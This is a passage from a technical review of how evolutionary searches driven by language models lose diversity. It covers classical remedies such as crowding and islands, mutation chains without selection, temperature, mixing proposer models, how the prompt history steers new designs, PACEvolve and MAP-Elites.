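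Small changes to the rule can make it ineffective. In probabilistic crowding, parent and child survive with probabilities proportional to their scores. *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2018) proves that on TwoMax this hardly improves on random search, even given exponential time, because the two scores are so close that parent and child are almost equally likely to survive. Similarly, if two agents scored 62% and 60%, the better one would survive with a probability of only about 51%.

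A restart discards a stalled population and begins the search again, usually keeping a record of the best design so far. This undoes any takeover, but the search has to rediscover what it lost, which is a serious drawback when each generation requires thousands of agent runs.

*Island models* divide the population into groups that evolve separately and sometimes exchange members. A design can quickly take over its own island without immediately affecting the others. *RankEvolve* (2026), a search for document-retrieval algorithms, periodically sends the best programs from each island to its neighbours and bars those programs from migrating again. It also uses the quality-diversity algorithm MAP-Elites within each island.

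How often to migrate has to be chosen carefully, because migration can raise scores while reducing diversity. In *Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (2016), every migration had both effects on TwoMax. The islands stayed diverse for longer than a plain algorithm but did not find both peaks. Crowding, sharing and clearing found both. Clearing is a relative of sharing that lets only the best members of each neighbourhood keep their scores. These three methods did worse than the others on a task with a single peak, so protecting diversity in this way slows a search when there is only one peak to find.

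Keeping islands completely isolated can also make a search fail. Sudholt describes a family of functions in which each block of a string can be filled with ones or zeros. Both score equally well at first, but zeros stop earning points after a while. A single population eventually fills a block with zeros and gets stuck, and so do islands that never exchange members. Islands that exchange members at suitable intervals solve the problem efficiently, because those that filled the block with ones can repopulate the others.

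The closest evidence from searches with language models concerns data analysis. Li and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs*, evolved small programs that turn the columns of a table into more useful inputs for a prediction model. Each of five islands specialised in one kind of transformation, such as ratios or time lags. Of the ten altered versions they tested on 29 datasets, the one with a single pool lost the most performance. The unaltered method started a transfer when an island stalled and drew on a partner island that had helped before. Transfers at fixed intervals, or from a randomly chosen island, did worse. Because the single pool removed both the specialisation and the separation of the islands, the result does not isolate the benefit of separation.

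### A test of the remedies on prompt search

In an appendix, Wang, Hu and Bing compare several of these remedies on one problem, finding prompts that get GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to sort Yelp reviews into five ratings. Each method could try up to 10,000 shortened prompts, and the results are averages over three starting prompts. By default, PromptQuine has a population of 30 prompts, produces 50 new ones per generation and draws six prompts (20% of the population) for each tournament. By Goldberg and Deb's formula, one family can then take over the population in under three generations of a run that lasts about 200.

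The baseline was a simple genetic algorithm in which parents and offspring compete for the same places. The alternatives added the following measures:

- random choice of parents in place of tournaments;
- random parents together with a ban on repeating the same deletion from the same parent;
- a temporarily larger population whenever average scores stalled, so that weaker prompts could reproduce;
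- a partial restart after five stalled generations, which replaced the population with randomly mutated offspring regardless of their scores;
- fitness sharing based on how many deletions two prompts had in common.

PromptQuine uses regularised evolution, which discards all the parents and selects the next population only from the new prompts. A prompt with a lucky score therefore cannot stay in the population for long, and its lineage survives only if its descendants also score well.

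Most of the alternatives finished with lower scores than both versions of PromptQuine. Between 4,000 and 10,000 prompts, most of them made very little progress in shortening the prompts, which Wang, Hu and Bing interpret as stagnation. Restarts were an exception, and did best among the alternatives. Like regularised evolution, they remove the old population. Fitness sharing improved slowly. Wang, Hu and Bing suggest that regularised evolution gives a good balance between speed and quality, though not the best possible results, and they expect that some of the other methods could do better with more computation.

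This is useful evidence that discarding old winners can help, but the test is narrow. It covers one dataset and one weak model, chosen because premature convergence was a particular problem there. The results appear only as curves of the search's own reward and of prompt length, with no accuracy figures for new reviews. The comparison also leaves out crowding and islands.

Fitness sharing was unlikely to work in this setup. Its radius was two deletions, so it penalised only prompts that were identical or one deletion apart, whereas the TwoMax proofs use a radius of half the string length. The reward can also be negative when the model gives wrong answers, and dividing a negative number by the number of neighbours raises it. Unless the scores were shifted first, sharing could have rewarded prompts for having many neighbours.

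PromptQuine makes new prompts by random deletion, which doesn't favor any kind of prompt. The stagnation in this test therefore came from selection and from the limits of what deletion can produce. Agent searches usually use a language model to generate new designs, and the model's bias toward certain designs can narrow the search further.

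## How language models narrow the variants they propose

A language model's training makes some edits to a design far more likely than others, and the same edits stay likely each time the search calls the model. A search can therefore lose variety before selection removes any candidates.

### Random edits and learned edits

Genetic programming, which predates language models, usually treats a program as a tree. Its standard mutation operator picks a random node and replaces the branch below it with a new, randomly grown one. The result is often useless, but the operator has no bias towards the kind of program people write. In all but the smallest programs, the next mutation is unlikely to undo the change, because it would have to pick the same node, or one above it, and happen to grow the old branch again.

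A language model asked to modify a parent program writes a new one that is plausible given the parent and the instruction. It is a useful proposer because most of its programs run and many of its changes make sense. But plausible programs are a small part of all possible programs, and the model assigns the most probability to forms like those in its training data.

Ran and colleagues write the proposal step as a mixture. If H is the history of the search and p is a principle, or design idea, then the next candidate x comes from

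q(x | H) = Σ_p q(x | p, H) · P(p | H).

This is the same as picking an idea p with probability P(p | H) and then writing one version of it, so a newly worded variant can still repeat an old idea.

The tendency towards familiar forms gets stronger when each output becomes the next input. Suppose a model turns program A into program B 95% of the time, and B back into A 95% of the time. A chain of mutations that reaches either one will alternate between them for about 20 steps on average before it produces a different program.

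### Three hundred mutations without selection

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Can Gurkan, Forrest Stonedahl and Uri Wilensky removed selection to isolate the effect of the language model that proposes mutations. They gave the model a program, asked for one mutated version and made that version the next parent, regardless of how well it worked. Each chain ran for 300 accepted mutations. When the model broke the rules of the programming language, it received the error and tried again.

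The programs steer an agent around a grid using loops, conditions, sequences, a few sensors and four actions. To separate structure from detail, Gurkan and colleagues also recorded each program's skeleton, which keeps the loops and conditions but replaces every action, direction and sensor with a placeholder. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same skeleton as "if there is a hazard on the right, turn right, otherwise do nothing".

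The first experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, to run 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. Of these chains, 71% visited fewer than 100 distinct programs and 87% visited fewer than 20 skeletons, with a median of about 10 skeletons. The classical operator, starting from the same programs and limited to trees four levels deep, averaged about 270 programs and 143 skeletons. The language therefore allowed far more structures than the model usually produced.

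Most chains found little new after 50 to 100 steps. Many then repeated short loops, often of only two programs. In one chain, the model alternated between the same two programs for most of the 300 steps. Others circled within a small group of programs for dozens of steps, then jumped to a different group and got stuck there. Under the most repetitive instructions, nearly every loop between skeletons had a length of one, meaning the mutation left the structure unchanged.

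Gurkan and colleagues then ran four of the instructions 30 times each from a single starting program. The table gives the averages.

| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
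| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

With the first instruction, the model matched random mutation. Gurkan and colleagues found such effects hard to predict. From the smallest starting program, a request for "structural changes" produced 124 programs, while a request for a variant that "introduces a change to the existing structure" produced 28. In their full results, however, the most diverse chains mostly came from a few instructions. Only 20 of the 150 chains reached 20 skeletons, and 15 of those used just five of the 50 instructions, including all four that asked for something "creative" or "exploratory". Asking for bold changes is a reasonable first guess, but a better way to choose a prompt is to run a short chain without selection, as Gurkan and colleagues recommend.

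The starting program affects the text of the variants more than their structure. Five instructions that asked for slight or minor changes each produced only four different programs from the smallest starting program. A longer program has more details to swap, so from the largest one each instruction produced between 155 and 241 programs, but still only four to seven skeletons.

The last experiment compared five models in seven settings, because two of the models ran both with and without reasoning. Reasoning is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote as few as six distinct programs, all with the same skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 301 distinct programs and 225 skeletons. Reasoning increased variety in both models that were tested with and without it. Gurkan and colleagues leave the cause open. It could be the extra computation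 or a difference in how these models handle code.

This comparison is weak because each combination of model and instruction ran only once, and a single chain can mislead. In the first experiment, one chain with the "exploratory modifications" instruction produced 162 programs, while later chains from the same start averaged 269. GPT-5 Mini without reasoning also needed extra retries and a backup model that did use reasoning, which makes the comparison less reliable. None of the five models was the largest in its family.

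The study covers one toy language and measures only the form of the code. The programs had no task, so nobody knows whether the 143 random skeletons included anything useful, or whether the model's few skeletons produced varied behaviour. The model also received no scores or earlier programs, while proposers in real searches usually receive both. Selection might even help by getting a model to stop repeating itself. The experiment does show that a proposer can narrow a search on its own.

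### Deleted code that comes back

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) looks for repetition in complete searches that included selection. Its dataset, EvoTrace, holds 121 runs of four systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) on six mathematical problems in Python and ten programming-contest problems in C++. Five language models wrote the edits, and each run lasted 100 iterations.

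In the median run, about 30% of the lines added to new programs matched a line that the same lineage had deleted earlier. The typical gap between deletion and return was five iterations, and the share of returning lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs, by a median of 0.3 percentage points per iteration. In one run, an edit changed an optimisation routine's cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. A later edit restored the old line exactly, and the line then disappeared and returned again.

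The 30% figure may overstate exact repetition. The main text describes identical lines, but according to an appendix, the rate also counts lines that return with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing. Some returns are also harmless, since reversing a bad edit is sensible and short lines such as a closing bracket occur in almost any program. Part of the rise probably occurs because the list of deleted lines grows throughout a run, which gives each new line more chances to match. Pelleriti and colleagues give no figure for how often human programmers restore deleted lines. Still, the pattern appeared in all four systems and with all five models, so it isn't specific to one setup.

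Whether a model writes patches or rewrites the whole program may matter as much as which model it is. On one contest problem, when DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote patches, about 20% of the code lines it changed were old lines with new numbers, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program each time. This is only one problem, but builders can easily try both methods.

Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model sort every edit into nine types, with more than one label allowed. It agreed well overall with a person who labelled 200 edits without seeing its answers. Changes to numeric settings were the most common type. Other types more often came with a higher score:

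- replacing a core part of the algorithm, with an odds ratio of 1.55;
- making the same computation cheaper, with 1.61;
- adding or removing an outside library, with 3.58.

The last figure is the least reliable, because it rests on 104 edits and this was the only label on which the judge and the person agreed poorly. Two thirds of edits had at least two labels, so the effects of the types are hard to separate. A correlation also doesn't prove that a search would improve if its proposer attempted more structural changes. Tuning still has some value, since it was about 1.3 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general, although a standard tuning program often did the tuning just as well.

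In runs of 100 iterations, typically only four to six edits separated the starting program from the best one, so most iterations produced variants that did not lead to the best program.

When Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the prompt from each of 36 record-setting steps ten times, it almost never wrote the same program again. The new programs reached a median of 76% of the original score. Resampling a prompt therefore changes the code, but the new programs may still use the same ideas.

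### Whether different models have the same habits

Replacing the proposer with another model would add little diversity if all models tended to produce similar answers. The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, which had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

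Much of this similarity comes from the shared question. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. The median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers grouped the answers. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

Counting ideas avoids the problems of embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, and 80% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The next most common metaphor, a sculptor, appeared in 18%, and some answers included several metaphors. In the earlier study's data from 43 other models, 90% of answers used the river. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity.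 The researchers started collecting human answers for comparison but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

These answers have one dominant idea and many rare ones. If agent designs follow the same pattern, a short search will miss most of the rare ones. An idea with a 1% chance per proposal has about a one in four chance of appearing in 30 proposals. However, metaphors are very different from agent code, and models may differ more when they write programs.

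### Raising the temperature

The obvious way to get rarer ideas is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples. If the model gives option i the probability p_i, then at temperature T the probability becomes

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

If three designs have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 1.3 changes them to about 83%, 14% and 3%, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 70%, 22% and 7%. Real systems apply the formula to one token at a time, so the probabilities of whole designs don't follow it exactly.

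*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that temperature, when applied to whole outputs, cannot make an output with zero probability possible or change which outputs are more likely than others. The second limit probably matters more for design search, because models give almost any text some tiny probability. The familiar design remains the most likely at every temperature, and raising the temperature moves some of its probability to broken code.

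Training can also make a model less responsive to temperature. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), a study of language models playing games, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the diversity score of the original Qwen3-8B model by 0.73, but that of a fine-tuned copy by only 0.09. The models that propose variants in agent searches are normally heavily trained, so they may respond to temperature more like the fine-tuned copy.

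Very high temperatures can make the text more varied while making its content less varied. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, three copies of a model talked to one another with no set topic. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary about 36-fold but reduced the embedding distance between the beginning of the conversation and its later part from 0.15 to 0.02. Models often write incoherent text at such settings, and different pieces of nonsense may have similar embeddings.

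Gurkan and colleagues also cite work by Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2026), in which models repeatedly turned text into images and images back into text. Across 700 such loops and seven temperature settings, the images converged on 12 motifs.

Moderate changes in temperature are safer but don't remove the differences between models. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) varied the temperature from 0 to 1.3 in evolutionary searches and found that the models' ability to make small improvements remained closely related to their results.

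### Changing the instruction

In the mutation chains, one change of wording raised the average number of skeletons from 1.7 to 140. No temperature test showed an effect nearly as large, though the tests use different measures and tasks.

Outside code, the benefits are less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request across 12 topics and 15 models. Telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective number of dimensions the answers occupied in embedding space from 44 to 120, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Asking the model to work out what most models would write and then do something else gave almost the same figure.

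Both prompts reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the number of answers it could not classify roughly doubled, so some of the apparent variety may come from vague answers.

A design search could rotate its instructions, asking for a small repair in one proposal and a new control flow in the next. The mutation chains don't test this, because each chain kept the same wording for all 300 steps. They do suggest that the choice of wordings matters, so rotating among five ways of asking for a slight change would probably add very little.

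### Mixing models

In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) ran the most direct test of several proposers. They evolved programs for the game Core War using MAP-Elites, which divides possible behaviour into a grid of cells and keeps the best program found in each. One axis combined a program's length with its survival time, and the other recorded how much of the simulated computer's memory it touched.

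They compared a single process using one model, four processes that all used the same model, and four processes that each used a different one: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. At the end of each round, the processes in each group of four exchanged their best programs. The single process made 250 model calls per round and each process in a group made 62, so the totals were almost equal. The table shows the combined grids after the last round.

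| Proposers | Cells filled | Sum of scores over filled cells |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one process | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| One model, four processes | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four models, four processes | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Splitting the work among four copies of one model filled no more cells, so the wider range in the mixed group probably came from differences in how the models write Core War programs. The exchanges between processes support this. When a process received a program from a different model, the program landed in an empty cell 42% to 48% of the time, compared with 9% to 35% when it came from a copy of the same model.

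The results on quality are less certain. The best programs from the mixed groups, whichever model wrote them, did better against human-written opponents, but several of the gaps were no larger than the variation between a handful of runs. Donaghy and Rastogi also contradict themselves on the summed scores. The mixed group ranks first in their table, but the groups using one model score highest according to the caption to their chart. The mixed group filled the most cells according to both. The totals aren't broken down by model, so the best single model might have matched the mixture.

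*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* tested 13 ways to restore diversity in conversations between models, including combining model families, and none worked reliably. Training a model to produce varied output made separate conversations differ more, but only because each broke down into different nonsense. Most conditions had three runs per model, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit. The conversations also had no task or score, which makes them a poor guide to design search.

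Ran and colleagues tested remedies in searches that did have scores. They tried higher temperatures, several language models and web search on molecule design. Of 65 runs, 74% still showed some evidence of collapse onto a few principles, and 54% met all three of their conditions for collapse. In their main tests, which also covered graphics-chip programs and networks, the figures were 78% and 55% of 161 runs. The two sets of runs aren't a matched comparison, but the figures don't suggest a large improvement. The remedies could make the candidates more varied, but the same principle still dominated those the search kept.

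The difference from Core War may come from how proposals were selected. Donaghy and Rastogi's grid kept an unusual program if it was the best in its own cell. Most of the searches that Ran and colleagues studied had no such protection for new principles.

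## How the record of past attempts steers new designs

A search can keep every design it has tested and still build on very few of them, because the proposer uses the designs in its prompt as templates for the next one. Choosing which earlier designs go into the prompt therefore acts as a second round of selection.

Putting the whole record in the prompt doesn't remove this effect. Suppose a search starts with seven different, equally good ideas, and each new design copies the idea of a randomly chosen earlier one. If several early designs happen to copy the same idea, it fills more of the record, so later designs are more likely to copy it too. In the long run, the most common idea accounts for 37% of all designs on average, up from 14% at the start. Ideas don't die out as they would in a population of fixed size, but luck in the first few rounds largely determines which one becomes the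 most common.

### Three ways to fill the prompt

El and colleagues tested how much the contents of the prompt matter by running the Meta Agent Search loop and changing only which designs the proposer saw. Each run began with seven known agents, including one that takes a majority vote over several answers and one in which copies of the model debate each other. The proposer, GPT-4o, then wrote 30 new agents, one at a time, with GPT-3.5 as their base model. El and colleagues compared three rules for what GPT-4o saw. Under the first, it saw all earlier designs and their scores. Under the second, it saw only the seven starting designs. Under the third, it saw the seven designs with the best scores so far.

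The table gives the test scores of the agent that did best on the training tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Best starting agent | All past designs shown | Seven starting designs shown | Seven best designs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
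| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

GPT-4o did worse on average with the full record in its prompt than when it never saw its own earlier designs. El and colleagues conclude that this kind of search gains little from its history unless it selects the good parts. But the averages depend heavily on MGSM, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the gap between the first two rules. On the other three benchmarks, showing everything and showing the seven best scored almost the same, at 55.9 and 55.8. Each setting had only three runs, and these differed by several points, so the data are not enough to rank the second and third rules. The results are still good reason to doubt that a longer record is automatically better, at least for models of GPT-4o's generation.

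With the full record, the cost of writing each new agent also rose steadily as the prompt grew, and the resulting agents cost the most to run. They may have cost more because GPT-4o kept adding steps to already elaborate designs, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Why dissimilar agents were not good news

Showing the seven best designs produced agents that overlapped more in which tasks they solved than showing the seven starting designs did. This is expected because the best designs can become more alike over time, while the starting designs stay the same.

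Coverage, the share of questions that at least one agent solved, averaged 95.9% with the starting designs, 94.4% with the seven best and 94.2% with the full record. The starting designs' lead was small and varied by benchmark. They led the full record by six points on MGSM but came last on MMLU, by two questions out of 128.

The agents written from the full record were the least similar of all, more likely because many of them were bad than because a long history protects diversity. On the MGSM training questions, the 15 best agents of each run solved an average of 22% when GPT-4o saw the full record and 43% when it saw the seven best designs. Cosine similarity rises with accuracy, so chance alone would give these two groups similarities of about 0.22 and 0.43, regardless of how their designs differed.

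El and colleagues exclude agents that solved nothing but keep agents that solved very little. On MGSM, the dissimilar agents together covered the fewest questions, though they should have covered more if their skills were complementary.

### The same question with newer models

*LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on a different task. A constraint model describes a problem, such as assigning aircraft to flights, in a form that a general solver can work on. Two correct models of the same problem can take very different amounts of time to solve, and the experiments used DeepSeek V4 Flash to write faster models. Each strategy had 100 attempts at each of eight problems, repeated three times. The table shows four of the ten strategies.

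| Earlier attempts in the prompt | Mean speedup (95% interval) | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.55 (1.12–2.28) | 1.04 |
| Five fastest | 1.74 (1.18–2.55) | 1.44 |
| None | 1.99 (1.27–3.18) | 1.75 |
| Five that are fast but behave differently | 2.26 (1.44–3.65) | 1.48 |

The last strategy starts with the fastest attempt. It then adds others one by one, giving equal weight to an attempt's speed and to how much its running times on the training problems differ from those of the attempts already chosen. Two attempts that are slow on the same problems count as similar, even if their code differs.

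The full record again came last, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily change. The top strategy's mean also depends heavily on one run that achieved a 251-fold speedup. If that run had found no improvement, the mean would have been about 1.8, lower than the mean for using no earlier attempts.

Runs without a record typically found their best model by attempt 26, while runs using the other strategies kept improving until between attempts 48 and 78. The runs without a record also generated about twice as much text as those with the full record, apparently because the model had to work out the same decisions from scratch each time.

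*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) tested 12 simple search procedures that feed earlier attempts back into the prompt. It compared them with independent attempts to improve the same starting solution, using equal numbers of tokens. The five tasks included job scheduling, route planning and prompt writing, and the models included Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash. The procedures that reused earlier attempts produced less varied candidates than the independent attempts, and the variety fell as the search went on. Sakarvadia and colleagues suspect that the prompt keeps reinforcing whatever it already contains.

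Their comparison may exaggerate the difference because it measures a search's diversity within short stretches, usually of 15 candidates, but measures the diversity of independent attempts across the whole set. A search that moved slowly through many ideas would look uniform within each stretch.

Less variety didn't always mean worse results. On every task, several of the 12 procedures beat independent attempts, although most of the 12 did worse than independent attempts in circle packing. The best procedure depended on the task and the model.

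### Pruning, backtracking and exchange in PACEvolve

The search system *PACEvolve* is an attempt to keep the useful parts of the record and limit the harm from the rest. It starts from three problems:

- **Context pollution.** As failures pile up in the record, the proposer tends to persist with flawed ideas that appear there again and again.
- **Stagnation.** Runs that don't find a good solution early rarely find one later. The paper calls this "mode collapse" and suggests that summaries of past attempts pull new ones towards the same ideas.
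- **Weak exchange.** Searches with several islands usually copy the best programs across on a fixed schedule, which can disrupt an island that is improving and come too late for one that is stuck.

*Pruning* deals with the first problem. The system stores broad ideas separately from the experiments that test them. In each round, the proposer brainstorms several ideas, and a language model merges each one with an existing idea or adds it as a new one. The proposer then chooses an idea and writes a specific experiment. Once an idea has more than 20 experiments, the system condenses them into a short summary. When there are more than five ideas, a language model drops the least promising. A permanent log of past experiments keeps the search from repeating them.

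This shortens the prompt, but it is also strong selection. A stepping stone looks much like an idea that deserves to go.

*Backtracking* deals with stagnation. Let s(t) be the best error so far and r the target, often zero. The progress in a round is the share of the remaining gap that it closes, and the system keeps a running average m of this progress:

R(t) = (s(t−1) − s(t)) / (s(t−1) − r)

m(t) = 0.85 · m(t−1) + 0.15 · R(t)

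When m falls below 0.001, the system returns to an earlier state and deletes everything since then from the prompt. It is more likely to pick an early state than a recent one. If a round closes half the gap after a long standstill, m jumps to about 0.075, and the system then backtracks after 27 rounds without progress.

*Adaptive exchange* gives a stuck island a second option, which is to combine its work with another island's. The choice depends on A, the share of its original gap that each island has closed. Let A₁ be the value for the stuck island, A₂ the value for the best other island, and S = 1 − |A₁ − A₂| their similarity. With two islands, the weights are

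backtrack: max(0, A₁ − A₂) + S(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)

combine: max(0, A₂ − A₁) + S·A₁·A₂

When both islands have closed 10% of their gaps, the stuck island backtracks 99% of the time. When both have closed 90%, it combines 99% of the time, and when one has closed 20% and the other 80%, it combines about 91% of the time. The rule therefore makes successful islands more alike late in the search. This may be the right choice for the final score, but it makes separate solutions harder to keep.

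The ablation added the remedies one at a time and ran each version ten times, for 1,000 rounds per run, on the task of recovering an equation of motion from data. The plain version only added a summary of each attempt to the prompt. Pruning improved the average and the best runs but left the worst ones stuck, because it never removes the leading idea, even when it is a dead end. Backtracking freed the stuck runs but slightly worsened the best ones, because it left fewer rounds for refinement.

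*PACEvolve* shows these steps in a chart and gives figures only for the last one, the move from one island to two. The figures are base-10 logarithms of the error, so −6 means an error of one millionth, and lower is better.

| Version | Best run | Best quarter of runs reach | Mean | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve, for comparison | −7.11 | −5.79 | −5.40 | −4.02 |
| PACEvolve, one island | −8.23 | −6.33 | −5.87 | −4.71 |
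| PACEvolve, two islands with exchange | −8.24 | −7.64 | −6.11 | −4.73 |

The second island mostly helped runs that were already doing well. It was added at the same time as the exchange rule, so their effects can't be separated from these figures alone.

This is reasonable evidence that managing the record stops some runs from getting stuck. The ablation doesn't measure diversity, so it provides no direct evidence about it. The task also has an exact score that takes under a second to compute, whereas agent scores are noisy. With noisy scores, a lucky test would count as progress and delay backtracking when the search was stuck.

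### Groups of agents that read one another

A group discussion also builds a record, and each contribution becomes part of the prompt for the next. For *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) collected more than 10,000 research proposals from such groups. Typically, three agents discussed a topic for several rounds and then produced one proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics in each setting.

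Chen and colleagues conclude that dense communication between agents speeds up premature convergence. Discussions started out more varied when agents wrote down their first ideas without seeing anyone else's. Splitting the agents into changing subgroups restored some variety midway and made disagreement last longer.

The opening of a discussion can strongly anchor what follows. In groups with a leader, the other agents' contributions had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening, compared with 0.44 to the first speaker's opening in groups of agents playing first-year PhD students. Agents deferred to an earlier speaker in about 61% of the sessions with a leader and openly disagreed in fewer than 1%. Some of the similarity to the leader's opening is expected, because the leader had assigned each agent its subject.

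The final proposals fit the conclusion about dense communication less well. Follow-up tests compared agents that always saw the full discussion with agents that wrote their first ideas blind. When DeepSeek-V3 agents played senior researchers, the effective number of distinct proposals per topic (the Vendi score) was 3.13 with the full discussion and 2.67 with blind writing, and the full discussion scored higher on all 20 topics. When the agents played PhD students, the two conditions did not clearly differ. GPT-5.1 also produced more variety with the full discussion, scoring 2.82 compared with 2.53 for blind writing and 1.66 for an ordinary discussion. Blind writing may therefore increase the variety of first ideas but not of final proposals.

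The finding on group size is also weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues report that diversity per agent, the Vendi score divided by the number of agents, fell from 1.03 to 0.47 as groups grew from three agents to seven. But the Vendi score itself rose slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32. The score measures the diversity of 50 proposals from 50 sessions, so there is little reason to expect it to grow in proportion to the number of agents in each session.

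These groups did not see proposals from other sessions, so the scores measure how often separate discussions produce similar proposals. A design search, by contrast, passes its record from one design to the next, which gives an early idea many more chances to spread.

### When the record is worth the copying

Showing a proposer an earlier design helps it learn from that design but also makes it more likely to copy it. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile seems to depend partly on how good the proposer's unaided guesses are. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model had to decide what information a learning program receives and what it gets rewarded for. On two grid-world tasks, 30 independent designs averaged success rates of 2.1% and 0.8%, and even the best of them fell far short of the 97% and 76% that an evolutionary search reached.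 The search used selection as well as feedback, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the record of past designs.

Past attempts are also more useful when they come with reliable feedback. Wang and colleagues gave agents five attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks. Without test results, independent attempts solved 72.3% of the tasks, and attempts that each revised the previous one solved 69.3%. With test results, revision solved 87.1% within five attempts, against 82.0% for independent attempts. These were attempts at tasks rather than new designs, but the same explanation probably applies to both. Unless feedback shows that an attempt failed, a model mainly imitates it instead of learning from the failure.

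The record may also become more valuable as the budget grows. In *ReAPO* (2026), a small model given only a few attempts solved competition mathematics problems slightly more often when those attempts were independent. At large budgets, the model needed about 1.7 times as many answers with independent attempts to match the success rate it reached when it saw a failed attempt before trying again.

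Some searches favor successful designs but still draw on the whole archive. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) picks earlier designs with a probability that rises with their success rate and falls with the number of times they have already been picked. A leading design therefore loses some of its advantage each time it is used as a template, and every design keeps some chance of selection.

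Another option is to work without a record at first and use one later. Sakarvadia and colleagues spent part of the budget on independent attempts, then started an ordinary search from the best of them. This improved the results of three established systems by 2% to 21%, even with the first stage counted toward the budget. Michailidis and colleagues similarly left earlier attempts out of the prompt for the first ten rounds, and their best strategy's mean speedup fell from 2.26 to 1.65. That drop could be noise, given how much one run contributed to the higher figure. Ten rounds may also have been too few to find good templates, whereas Sakarvadia and colleagues switched only after the independent attempts had stopped producing gains.

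## Quality-diversity algorithms

The classical remedies for lost diversity mostly delay the point at which one family of designs takes over the population. A quality-diversity algorithm reserves separate places in its archive for different kinds of design, so a strong design can displace only designs of its own kind. The best-known example is MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. Many searches with language models use it or borrow its central idea.

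### The MAP-Elites algorithm

Mouret and Clune (2015) gave the first full description of MAP-Elites in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a way to score designs and a few descriptors, which are measured features that tell designs apart, such as height and weight for robots, or cost per task and number of model calls for agents. The user then divides each descriptor into ranges, and each combination of ranges is a cell that holds at most one design.

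1. Create some starting designs, measure the score and descriptors of each, and put each one in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and use its design as the parent.
3. Make a changed copy of the parent. In a search over agents, this is the proposer's job.
4. Test the new design and record its score and descriptors.
5. If its cell is empty or holds a design with a lower score, put the new design there. Otherwise discard it.
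6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out.

Once a design occupies a cell, its score no longer affects its chance of becoming a parent. With five filled cells, the weakest design is the parent in 20% of rounds, compared with 4% under tournaments of two. A design's offspring often land in other cells, so a weak design can lead to a strong one elsewhere in the grid. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better designs for individual cells than separate searches that each aimed at a single cell.

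### A worked example

Suppose a search over agents uses cost and the number of model calls as descriptors. After some rounds, four of the nine cells contain an agent. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solves.

| Cost per task | 1–2 calls | 3–6 calls | 7 or more calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cent | 0.48 | empty | empty |
| 1–5 cents | 0.66 | 0.74 | empty |
| Over 5 cents | empty | empty | 0.71 |

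The usual summary of such a grid is the QD-score, the sum of the scores in all filled cells. If A[c] is the design in cell c and f its score, which must not be negative, then

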